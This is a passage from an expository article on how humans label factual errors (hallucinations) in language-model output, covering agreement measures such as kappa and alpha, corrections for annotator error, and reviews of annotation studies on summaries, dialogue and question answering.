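# Human annotation of factual errors and the limits of the gold standard

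## How a factual error is labelled and how agreement is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make factual errors, which are statements that are false or unsupported by the source the model was given. These errors are commonly called hallucinations. Researchers and companies publish hallucination rates for models, as well as scores for detectors, programs that flag suspect statements automatically. Both numbers are usually based on human labels. Annotators read the text and mark what is wrong, and researchers treat their verdicts as correct. Researchers call such a set of labels the gold standard.

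If the annotators overlook an error, the model that made it looks better than it is, and a detector that catches the error loses points for a false alarm. The accuracy of a gold standard is limited by how well its annotators could judge the material with the time and instructions they had.

### From a text to a rate

To produce a hallucination rate, researchers divide text into units, have annotators label each unit, combine the labels where several people judged the same unit, and count the errors. The unit can be a whole answer, a section, a sentence, a single checkable claim, or a span, which is any stretch of words an annotator marks as wrong. Researchers can combine labels by taking a majority vote, having another reviewer decide (adjudication), or recording how the votes split (a soft label).

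The error rate depends heavily on whether annotators label summaries, sentences or claims. If ten summaries have ten sentences each, and exactly one sentence in each summary is false, the error rate is 100% per summary and 10% per sentence. If sentences contain three claims on average and only one claim in each false sentence is false, the rate per claim is about 3%. All three rates come from the same correctly labelled text, so a reader cannot tell which model errs more by comparing one study's 10% per sentence with another's 3% per claim.

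With smaller units, annotators don't have to decide whether one wrong date makes a whole page false. But the text must first be split, and splitting can remove the error. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" is false, but if it is split into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911", both pieces are true, because she won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911.

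### Faithful to the source, or true in the world

Annotators also need to know what to check a statement against. Suppose a model summarises a newspaper article that wrongly gives the opening year of the Sydney Opera House as 1978. The sentence "The Sydney Opera House opened in 1978" is faithful, because the article supports it, but false, because the building opened in 1973. The sentence "Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House" is true, but unfaithful if the article never mentions the architect. A summary that silently corrected the year to 1973 would also fail a strict faithfulness check, because it would contradict the article.

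An annotator can judge faithfulness by carefully comparing a text with its source. To judge truth, the annotator has to find evidence, decide whether to trust it, and decide what to do when there is none. This extra work probably helps explain why most human evaluations measure faithfulness. Their error rates include true statements that the source does not support and leave out false statements copied from it, so they can be higher or lower than the share of statements that are actually false.

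### Cohen's kappa on a worked example

When two people label the same units, researchers can compare their labels. Suppose annotators A and B each read the same 100 sections of machine-written text. Each flags 10 sections as containing an error, with 2 in common.

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **A passes** | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

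The two annotators gave the same verdict on 2 + 82 = 84 sections, so their raw agreement is 84%. Most of that agreement comes from the 82 sections that neither flagged, and two people who rarely flag anything will often pass the same section whether or not they read it carefully. The computational linguist Artstein notes that accidental agreement can be very high when annotators label rare phenomena.

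Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, is a correction for this. First work out how often A and B would agree if each kept to their own flagging habits but flagged at random. Both would flag a given section with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.82. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

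$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

Here $P_o$ is observed agreement and $P_e$ is chance agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means the annotators agree less than they would by flagging at random. The same result is visible without the formula. Two people who each flag 10 sections out of 100 at random will have one flagged section in common on average, and A and B had two.

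Kappa is only 0.11 despite 84% raw agreement because flags are rare. If A and B had each flagged 50 sections and still agreed on 84, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares made-up tables of this kind. With labels split roughly evenly, raw agreement of 85% gave a kappa of 0.70. With about nine in ten labels on one side, the same raw agreement gave 0.32. A third table had 90% raw agreement but a kappa of −0.05, because the two raters never agreed on the rare label. Good models make few factual errors, so studies of those errors tend to have similarly skewed labels.

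Some statisticians think kappa is unfair when one class is much more common than the others. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* argues that two raters may put most cases in the common class because they correctly recognise that most cases belong there, and that they get no credit for this expertise under kappa. Kappa's chance model also assumes that raters guess all the time, which is not how people label. Gwet's AC1, an alternative coefficient, estimates chance agreement differently and is much less sensitive to skew. For A and B, it is about 0.80.

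So the same hundred sections yield 0.84, 0.80 or 0.11, depending on the measure. Which one matters depends on what the labels are for. The higher figures are reassuring to someone who wants to know whether A and B agree that most of the text is fine, but not to someone who wants a list of errors, since A and B flagged 18 different sections between them and agreed on only 2. Shankar and Bangdiwala describe a remedy that other statisticians proposed in 1990, which is to report agreement on positive and negative verdicts separately. For A and B, agreement is 20% on "error" and 91% on "no error", and these two figures together are more informative than any single coefficient. Raw agreement alone is the worst choice for finding errors, because an annotator who passed all 100 sections unread would agree with A on 90 of them, while B agrees with A on only 84.

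A kappa from a small sample with few errors is also imprecise. For A and B, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.36, so these 100 sections are not enough to distinguish fair agreement from chance. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, James (2026) urges authors to publish such intervals. James also warns that the familiar scale labelling ranges of kappa "moderate" or "substantial" is not universally accepted.

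### More annotators, missing labels and marked spans

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators who label the same items, and Fleiss's kappa extends this to any number of annotators. Fleiss's kappa scores each item by the share of annotator pairs who agree on it. If two of three annotators flag a section, one of the three pairs agrees, so the section scores one third. The average score over all items replaces the observed agreement $P_o$, and chance agreement is calculated from the overall proportion of each label. Every item must have the same number of labels.

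Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement, which helps when annotators skip items or work on overlapping batches. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement that chance would produce. Researchers can also choose how much each disagreement weighs. On a five-point scale of accuracy, a 4 against a 5 can cost less than a 1 against a 5. For two annotators with yes-or-no labels, alpha usually lands close to Cohen's kappa without being identical, since it pools both people's labels before estimating chance and adjusts for sample size. For A and B it is 0.12.

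Spans need a different approach because annotators decide for themselves where an error begins and ends. James describes a common method, which treats one annotator's spans as the reference and the other's as predictions, then computes an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If one annotator marks four spans, the other marks five, and three match exactly, F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or 0.67. Under exact matching, two annotators who mark the same mistake but place a boundary one word apart count as disagreeing. F1 also doesn't correct for chance agreement, so its values aren't directly comparable with kappa.

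### Why agreement is not accuracy

Reliability is agreement between raters, and validity is agreement with the right answer. *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, Artstein and Poesio's standard survey of the subject in computational linguistics, starts from the assumption that labels are reliable if the people who assign them agree. Disagreement between raters limits how accurate their labels can be, but high reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy. A and B gave opposite verdicts on 16 sections, so if each section has one right answer, at least 16 of their 200 labels are wrong. The table doesn't show whether they were right on the other 84 sections, since two raters who agree could both be right or both be wrong.

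Shared blind spots can raise agreement. An annotator's recall is the share of real errors they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of sound units they flag by mistake. Suppose 10% of sections contain an error, and two annotators each have a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If their misses are independent, raw agreement is about 86% and kappa about 0.21. If they instead miss the same half of the errors, say because neither knows any pharmacology and those errors are all about drug doses, raw agreement rises to 91% and kappa to 0.50. A study that reported only kappa would then look much better, although each annotator is exactly as accurate as before.

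Annotators can agree on a wrong label, and James lists ordinary ways in which this happens. Guidelines may be so simple that everyone applies them in the same wrong way, or a tight deadline may lead everyone to the same superficial judgement. Experts with the same training can share a bias. Low agreement doesn't prove that annotators made mistakes either, because the statement may be open to more than one reading. To learn whether labels are right, researchers need evidence from outside the group of annotators, such as errors that the researchers planted in the text.

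### How label errors bend a rate

Missed errors and false alarms carry over into the published number. The observed rate consists of the real errors that annotators catch plus the sound units that they flag by mistake:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{recall} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

If annotators have a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, they will measure a true error rate of 20% as 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 14%. They will measure a true rate of 10% as 9.5%, which is close only because their misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. In 1,000 sections, 100 of which contain an error, they catch 50 errors, miss 50, and wrongly flag 45 correct sections.

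| True rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 17% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 53% |
| 20% | 14% | 71% |
| 40% | 23% | 87% |

Annotators who miss half of all errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct items overstate the error rate when the true rate is below about 9.1%, and understate it when the true rate is higher. This crossing point is the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, or 0.05 / 0.55. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives it in general form for model judges, which are language models that label text in place of people. When errors are rare, false alarms cause most of the bias in the estimated rate, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation, where violations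 are scarce.

Annotators' mistakes also make differences between models look smaller. If a new model halves the true error rate from 20% to 10%, these annotators record a fall from 14% to 9.5%, a cut of about a third. The measured difference is always the true difference multiplied by recall minus the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.45.

The equation also runs backwards. Solving for the true rate gives

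$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

so that an observed 14% becomes (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.45 = 20% again. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave this correction to epidemiologists in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where the problem was to count the sick from the results of an imperfect medical test. It has lately come back into use for model judges, and recent papers show where it breaks.

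*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when recall barely exceeds the false-alarm rate, because the denominator is then close to zero. If recall were 10% and false alarms 5%, one percentage point of noise in the observed rate would move the corrected rate by 20 points. An observed rate below the false-alarm rate gives a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which corrects a model judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers, sets the estimate to zero in that case. The formula also cannot recover the true rate if the labeller flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports this for one batch screened by a model judge of customer-transaction agents, whose recall was about 0.2. Had the judge flagged one item in ten, the true share of defects would have been between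 29% and 56%.

A more basic difficulty is that the recall figure itself depends on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimate it from a calibration set, a smaller sample that both the model judge and humans have labelled, and openly treat the human verdicts as the truth. This is a reasonable way to correct for the model's errors, but it cannot correct for the humans'. The estimated true error rate depends heavily on recall. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an observed error rate of 14% implies a true rate of about 14% if the annotators' recall is 70%, but 36% if it is 30%. Few published error rates come with any estimate of annotator recall. Even a good estimate may not carry over from one kind of text to another, since people can be much better at catching a wrong date in a news summary than a wrong mechanism in a chemistry answer.

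### What 64 human evaluations reported

Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, examined how much of this a reader could check in published work. They screened 12,418 papers published between 2019 and 2024 in the main language processing conferences and journals, and found 731 that mentioned both hallucination and human evaluation. They read the 150 that used those terms most prominently and ended with 61 papers containing 64 separate human evaluations. About half concerned summarisation.

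Definitions varied in what annotators compared the text with, whether they counted unsupported statements or only contradicted ones, and how finely they sorted the errors. Faithfulness to the input was by far the most common standard. Only seven papers checked output against outside knowledge, and for 11 the survey team could not tell what the annotators had compared it with. Five evaluations gave no definition. One paper on hospital discharge notes counted missing information as hallucination if it could lead to mistakes in treatment, while another, on machine translation, kept omissions as a separate category. Another paper's test was whether a newspaper would have to print a correction. The vaguest definition began "no stuff that is not factual". *Confidently Nonsensical?* (2024), which draws on a survey of 171 practitioners in language processing and AI, also calls for explicit definitions.

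Annotators sorted text into categories in 28 evaluations, used rating scales in 14, marked spans in 12, and compared texts in pairs in 5.

Then there is what the papers left out.

| Detail of method | Evaluations that omitted it (of 64) |
|---|---|
| Steps to assure label quality | 41 |
| Annotators' pay | 37 |
| The interface annotators used | 34 |
| Which agreement measure, if any | 20 |
| Annotators' skills or subject knowledge | 19 |
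| Guidelines | 18 |
| Who the annotators were | 14 |
| Number of annotators | 11 |

Only eight evaluations supplied all ten details that the team looked for, and only six gave annotators examples of what to flag. Without the annotators' background, instructions and quality checks, a reader cannot even roughly estimate recall. One author read each surveyed paper and two later rechecked every entry, but the team did not test agreement on its own labels. Still, the omissions do not seem limited to this sample. Mei, Hsu and colleagues reviewed 284 papers on long-form text from 2023 to 2025 by hand against 20 reporting criteria in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, and also found widespread gaps.

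Schmidtová and colleagues found that, among papers that mention hallucination, the share that also mention human evaluation fell from 64% in 2019 to 44% in 2024, although their number rose from 23 to 326. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of hallucination papers that mention model judges rose from one to 40. Researchers still need human labels, because they have to validate a model judge against people on each new dataset or task.

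Of the 64 evaluations, 27 reported no agreement figure. Schmidtová and colleagues classed agreement as high in 20 of the other 37, medium in 15 and low in two, with 0.35 as the cutoff for low. They suspect that some researchers left out poor agreement scores, perhaps because reviewers hold a low score against a paper.

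## Agreement on factual errors in summaries and dialogue

Several of the label sets now used to score hallucination detectors come from studies of news summaries. *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark for automatic checks of factual consistency, pools labels from at least four such studies. In two of them, on the XSum and FRANK datasets, annotators had already faced the main difficulties that later annotators met.

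### One-sentence news summaries

XSum pairs each of 226,711 BBC articles with the one-sentence introduction that a journalist wrote for it. Models must produce such a sentence from the rest of the article. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, sampled 500 articles and took five summaries of each, one by the journalist and one from each of four neural systems of the time. They trained fluent English speakers in two pilot rounds, and three of them judged each of the 2,500 summaries.

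Annotators marked every span that the article did not support as either an intrinsic or an extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article, and an extrinsic one adds material that the article doesn't contain. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the article mentions both the man and the office but never says that he had held it. The reference summary, written by a journalist, gave the year of the election, 2016. The year is correct, but it is an extrinsic hallucination because the article doesn't mention it.

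By this test, 76.9% of the journalists' own sentences contained a hallucination, compared with 73.1% to 79.3% for the four systems. The journalists knew things that the body of the article left out. Maynez and colleagues therefore ran another round of annotation, in which annotators who could use Wikipedia and Google judged whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true. Even for the best system, BertS2S, over 90% of the hallucinations were wrong.

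These rates depend on a strict voting rule. A summary counts as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common, which works out to about 1,531 of the 2,000 system summaries (77%). But 1,869 summaries (93%) went on to the truth round because they had at least one mark, apparently from any annotator. So in about one summary in six, at least one annotator marked an unsupported span, but no word was marked by all three. Similarly, the truth round credited a hallucinated summary as factual only if all three annotators judged it true, so they may have disagreed about some of the hallucinations recorded as wrong.

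### FRANK and the question of which kind

A year later, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected human judgments of 2,250 machine summaries, 1,000 from XSum and 1,250 from CNN/DM, a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles with summaries averaging three sentences. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each of 4,942 sentences. They saw the sentence in the context of the whole summary and first decided whether it was factual, meaning consistent with the article. If it wasn't, they chose the kind of error.

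Pagnoni and colleagues took more care over annotation quality than many studies do. Workers had to finish a tutorial and score above 85% on a qualification test, and the researchers kept testing them on artificially generated errors during the job. Workers earned 50% more than the average American minimum wage, plus a bonus if they scored 60% or more on these later tests.

Fleiss's kappa was 0.58 for whether a sentence was factual, and on average 91% of the annotators agreed with the majority. The 91% is less impressive than it sounds because, with three annotators and two labels, at least two must agree, so the figure can't fall below 67%. It also implies that about 27% of sentences drew a 2–1 vote, since each such vote leaves one annotator in three in the minority. Two annotators picked at random would then agree on about 82% of sentences, and a kappa of 0.58 at that level of agreement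 means that roughly three labels in ten were "not factual". Errors were common in these summaries, so the drop in kappa that occurs when errors are rare doesn't explain much here.

The majority vote agreed with an expert much more closely than the individual workers agreed with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 on 201 items. Independent errors can explain the difference. If each worker errs on 10% of sentences, independently of the others, two workers will agree on 82% of sentences, as in FRANK, but a majority of three will be wrong on only 2.8%. That majority would reach a kappa of about 0.93 against a flawless expert. The measured 0.86 is a little lower, perhaps because the workers shared some mistakes or the expert made a few, though 201 items are too few to tell. Pagnoni and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the agreement with experts was only 0.65 for three crowdworkers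 and at most 0.74 for more than nine, so the training and instructions in FRANK probably helped.

Agreement fell when workers had to name the kind of error. FRANK has seven categories and an "other":

| Category | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation contradicts the article |
| Entity | The wrong person or thing, or a wrong attribute of it |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner is wrong |
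| Coreference | A pronoun or reference points to the wrong thing or to nothing |
| Discourse link | Statements are wrongly connected, for instance as cause and effect |
| Out of article | The information doesn't appear in the article |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to check |

Pagnoni and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.39 on these categories, with 73.9% of workers agreeing with the majority. They computed kappa only on sentences that all three workers had called not factual. Excluding the doubtful cases might have been expected to raise agreement.

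One reason for the drop is that a false sentence can often be corrected in more than one way. In the example that Pagnoni and colleagues use to explain their categories, the source text says that the FDA approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that a COVID-19 vaccine was still in trials. The summary says that the FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. They class this as an entity error because the vaccine should be the Ebola one. An annotator who took the sentence to be about COVID-19 could just as well call it a predicate error, because that vaccine was still in trials. The two annotators would agree that the sentence is false but label the error differently. Sentences may also contain several errors, and an annotator who lists one will disagree with one who lists two. More categories also leave more room for disagreement, although kappa partly allows for this because chance agreement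 falls too.

Low agreement on the type of error therefore undermines an overall hallucination rate much less than low agreement on whether there is an error. Disagreement about type does matter for claims about which errors a model makes or a detector misses, such as Pagnoni and colleagues' claim that entity and coreference errors were the most frequent in CNN/DM summaries.

FRANK also offers a rare chance to compare two labelling efforts on largely the same material, because its XSum summaries came from the same four systems whose outputs Maynez and colleagues had published. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 92% of these summaries, with rates of 83% for BertS2S and over 96% for an older system, the pointer-generator. In the earlier study, those two systems had hallucination rates of 73.1% and 75.3%, so the gap between them grew from about two points to at least 13. The voting rule probably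 accounts for a good part of the difference between the studies, since FRANK required two votes out of three for an error and Maynez and colleagues required three people to mark the same word. But the articles sampled weren't identical, the annotators differed, and FRANK also counted garbled grammar as an error.

Summaries that heavily reword the article seem harder to judge. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced an automatic check based on question answering, also collected human judgements on 200 sentences. Annotators agreed less about faithfulness on XSum than on CNN/DM, where models mostly copied from the article.

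The benchmarks preserve little of this uncertainty. To turn FRANK into a test set, *TRUE* took the majority vote on each sentence and labeled a summary consistent only if every sentence passed. If 2–1 votes were spread evenly over sentences, about six in ten three-sentence summaries would contain at least one. For SummEval, another set it used, *TRUE* labeled a summary consistent only if all three experts gave it the top score. A detector that agrees with an outvoted annotator is marked wrong, even if that annotator was right.

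### What dialogue adds

A news summary consists almost entirely of statements about the article, while conversation also includes opinions, small talk and greetings. A chatbot given a passage on the origins of jazz might reply, "It started in New Orleans. I love it, my dad used to play the trumpet!" The passage supports the first sentence. "I love it" is an opinion, and the remark about the father is a claim about the speaker that no passage could support and that is untrue of any program. Some annotators will call the reply unsupported, and others will treat the remark about the father as small talk and judge only the claim about New Orleans. A greeting makes no claim, so it is neither supported nor unsupported.

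Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, built a benchmark called BEGIN from replies of this sort. It has about 12,000 dialogue turns from neural systems trained on three collections of conversations in which the speaker draws on a background text. Annotators assessed how far each reply could be attributed to that text, regardless of whether it was true, but this criterion doesn't by itself settle how to label the example of the father and his trumpet. When tested against the labels, eight automatic metrics didn't reliably separate supported paraphrases from unsupported replies, and they got substantially worse as the background text grew longer. Other researchers have since relabelled some of BEGIN, as they have some of the XSum data, so part of that failure may be due to the original labels rather than the metrics.

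Summaries of conversations have a different problem, keeping track of who said or did what. Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023), in *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, labelled 1,340 sentences from 475 machine summaries of everyday chats and meetings. In one chat, Vanessa tells Lucas that all flights are full because students are returning from holidays. Lucas finds her a flight at 9:45 p.m. and she says she will book it. One summary sentence has Vanessa booking this flight "because students are returning from holidays". The only error is the word "because", which an annotator who checks names, times and actions one by one will miss.

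Such link errors and misdirected pronouns made up 24.0% of the errors in the meeting summaries and 11.3% of those in the chat summaries. Zhu and colleagues attribute some of them to models copying large chunks of a transcript, which left pronouns such as "he" or "this" in the summary with nothing to refer to. The annotator then has to guess who or what the model meant, and the sentence counts as true if the guess happens to fit.

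Zhu and colleagues first tried Amazon Mechanical Turk, as Pagnoni and colleagues had, but got no meaningful results even from workers who passed strict filters. They then turned to 12 students, nine of them doctoral students in language processing, and put them in six pairs. After a pilot, each pair labelled 10 chats and 10 meetings. Across the pairs, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.59 for whether a sentence contained an error, and from 0.25 to 0.44 for the kind of error. Each pair labelled different dialogues, so the differences in kappa could come from the annotators or the dialogues.

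Afterwards each pair met with one of the researchers and discussed every disagreement until they had a label they could all accept. They dropped the 0.3% of sentences for which they found none. The released dataset therefore shows full agreement on every sentence, though agreement was about 0.5 before discussion. Discussion removes slips and misread instructions, and the team kept notes on how they reached each decision, which few datasets offer. But discussion can also favour the more confident person, and because nobody outside the group relabelled the sentences, there is no way to tell how often that happened.

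*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) collected summaries that language models of various sizes wrote about particular topics in a dialogue, and found many factual errors regardless of model size. Models, including GPT-4, did poorly when asked to judge whether a summary was factual, and specialised detection tools could do better. As with BEGIN, these judgements were scored against human labels.

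### Real users and a repeated study

Ordinary chatbot users ask stranger questions than researchers do. For the AuthenHallu benchmark, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, drew 400 conversations from a public log of a million that users had with language models between April and August 2023. They kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two replies, which gave 800 question–reply pairs. They excluded topics that were mainly stories or code because they saw no objective standard for them.

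Three annotators with computer science degrees, drawn from the research team and its professional contacts, independently labelled the same 200 conversations. Fleiss's kappa on whether a reply contained a hallucination was 0.591. The lead annotator settled the disagreements, and one annotator then labelled the other 200 conversations alone, so agreement was not measured on that half of the benchmark. Ren and colleagues interpret the kappa as evidence that the task is well defined and the training effective, which seems generous. If 31.4% of the replies contained hallucinations, as in the benchmark overall, a kappa of 0.591 means that two annotators gave opposite verdicts on roughly 18% of replies.

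The definition of hallucination probably made the annotators' job harder. Ren and colleagues counted a reply as hallucinated if it conflicted with facts, with the earlier conversation or with the user's request. One user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model replied with a short description of the drug. That reply is labelled a hallucination because it doesn't answer the question, although many readers would call it a refusal or an evasion. Of the 251 hallucinated replies, 94 were labelled as conflicts with the request or the conversation, so more than a third weren't primarily about factual errors.

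All these studies report agreement within one team. *ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a new pair of annotators would reach the same result. It repeated part of a 2022 study by August and colleagues, in which three systems each wrote simple and technical definitions of 50 scientific terms, 300 definitions in all. Two annotators judged whether each definition contained factually incorrect information and, if it did, rated the severity from 1 to 4. Florescu and colleagues rebuilt the original interface from screenshots and used the same instructions and examples, which told annotators to search the internet when they didn't know. August and colleagues had done the annotation themselves, while the new annotators were two psychology doctoral students with no part in the research.

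| | Original study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, error or not | 0.59 | 0.466 |
| Alpha, severity | 0.55 | 0.132 |
| Definitions flagged by both annotators | 40% | 54% |
| Flagged by both: SVM reranker | 16% | 57% |
| Flagged by both: GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| Flagged by both: DExperts | 67% | 54% |

In the original study, the annotators jointly flagged four times as many definitions from DExperts as from the SVM reranker. In the repeat, the three systems were within six points of one another, and the SVM reranker, formerly the best, was nominally the worst. Florescu and colleagues also found that at least one annotator flagged 78% of the definitions from each system. The 2025 labels would therefore give a reader no reason to choose the system that the 2022 labels favored.

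The new annotators may have been less careful, since they reported spending about three hours on the 300 definitions, or 36 seconds each, while the researchers had estimated six hours. They may also have been stricter. All the participants said they had trouble with definitions that were incomplete or only slightly inaccurate, and the instructions gave no rule for these.

Florescu and colleagues then gave the 174 medical definitions to two medical students and the 42 physics definitions to a physics student and a physicist with a doctorate. Alpha rose to 0.682 in medicine and 0.790 in physics. They conclude that only domain experts should judge such definitions. That may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from these scores. The paper doesn't separately report the psychology students' agreement on these definitions, which may simply have been easier to judge than the rest.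 In physics, the percentages imply that both annotators flagged 39 definitions, both passed two and they disagreed on one. If they had disagreed on one more of the 39, alpha would have dropped from 0.79 to about 0.65.

### When annotators hold the answer

Agreement is much higher in two recent studies of question answering, where annotators had a correct reference answer prepared in advance. One is the basis of a competition for detectors of hallucinations in Arabic, described in *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset, HalluScore, contains 14,059 answers, one from each of 17 language models to each of 827 questions. Two annotators compared every answer with a verified reference and its supporting evidence. Cohen's kappa, computed separately for each model, ranged from 0.940 to 0.977.

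One question in the set is about the year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, but according to the reference, he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. A model's answer, "In the year 1945", is labelled "hallucinated", presumably because it accepts a false premise. An annotator without the reference might well look up the year, find 1945 and mark the answer correct.

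The competition's other dataset, HalluTruthQA, has 4,000 questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. Four domain experts, one for each field, verified the questions and reference answers. Two trained research assistants then reviewed the material and sent disputed cases back to the experts. Kappa was 0.92 on whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 on the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 on the finer type. Agreement fell as the categories became more detailed, as it did in FRANK, but it started far higher.

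Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected 900 English answers from three small models, 300 from each. One annotator labelled all of them and another independently labelled 300. The two agreed on 271 of the 300, with a kappa of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.88). Annotators checked each answer against the reference first and searched elsewhere only for details that the reference didn't settle. The researchers didn't log how often that was necessary, and they used the first annotator's labels as the gold standard without reconciling the 29 disagreements.

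| Study | Material | Agreement, error or not | Agreement on kind or severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Sentences of dialogue summaries | 0.39–0.59 | 0.25–0.44 (kind) |
| Florescu and colleagues | Scientific definitions | 0.47 | 0.13 (severity) |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Sentences of news summaries | 0.58 | 0.39 (kind) |
| Ren and colleagues | Replies to real users | 0.59 | none given |
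| Valjakka and colleagues | Answers with a reference | 0.81 | not applicable |
| Alansari and colleagues, HalluTruthQA | Answers with a reference | 0.92 | 0.86 and 0.80 (kind) |
| Alansari and colleagues, HalluScore | Answers with a reference | 0.94–0.98 | none given |

The coefficients differ, but that hardly matters for yes-or-no labels at these error rates. The balance of labels matters only a little more. If the annotators of AuthenHallu had disagreed just as often on material with as many errors as the 900 answers, their kappa would have been about 0.65 instead of 0.59, closing roughly a quarter of the gap to 0.81. Judging truth instead of faithfulness doesn't explain the gap either. Valjakka and colleagues, whose annotators judged truth, got higher agreement than Pagnoni and colleagues, whose annotators had the article in front of them, even though checking facts against the world ought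 to be harder than comparing a text with its source.

The more likely explanation is that annotators with a reference answer know where to look. Someone checking a summary has to find the relevant passage in the article for every part of every sentence, or notice that there isn't one, whereas someone with the reference "Paris" can see immediately that "Lyon" is wrong. Short answers also give annotators fewer chances to disagree. If two annotators disagree on 3% of claims and the disagreements are independent, they can disagree on at most 3% of one-claim answers but on up to 17% of texts with six claims.

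Written rules for doubtful cases probably help too. In HalluScore, an incorrect answer that expresses uncertainty counts as an ordinary error, not a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues told their annotators that "I am not sure" is never a hallucination, that a true detail missing from the reference is acceptable, and that "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination because of the date, even though Paris is the correct answer. Other researchers could reasonably choose different rules, but annotators who know the rules don't have to invent their own halfway through. The annotators of scientific definitions complained that they had no such rule for vague or incomplete text.

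HalluScore also filtered its questions for clarity and factual validity before anyone labelled an answer, which removed many of the cases on which careful people differ. Valjakka and colleagues found their lowest agreement, 0.69, on questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, and their highest, 0.83, on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The same two people labelled both sets under the same rules, so the questions probably made some difference, though the intervals are wide and overlap.

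None of these explanations has been tested directly on human annotators. None of these studies had the same people label the same answers with and without a reference, or varied only the length of the text. The closest is a pilot by Pagnoni and colleagues, in which annotators agreed less when rating whole summaries on a scale than when judging single sentences, but the pilot changed the scale and the unit together. The repeat of the 2022 study shows that a new pair of annotators can shift alpha by more than 0.1 with the same instructions. The choice of annotators could therefore explain a difference of that size between two studies, but the gap between 0.58 and 0.94 is too large to put down to that alone.

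Valjakka and colleagues ran a controlled test of the rules, but on model judges, all of which had the same reference answers. When they told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to flag anything the reference didn't support, its kappa with the human labels on one set of 300 answers was 0.02. When they told it to flag only contradictions and false details, kappa rose to 0.62. In that case, the reference was almost useless until the judge also had a rule for what the reference leaves out. Without such a rule, people may use common sense, or each may treat omissions differently.

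If a reference is wrong or out of date, two annotators who follow it faithfully will agree on the wrong label, and the agreement coefficient won't reflect the error. Reference answers also exist only for questions that someone has already answered, which excludes most long reports and many questions from real users.

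## FaithBench and labels between correct and wrong

Annotators who check short answers against a reference can follow a written rule for each kind of doubtful case. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of machine-written summaries, instead gives doubtful cases their own labels, so its annotators chose among four labels rather than two. The results show how much a hallucination rate and a ranking of models can change depending on which labels count as errors.

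### Summaries that split the detectors

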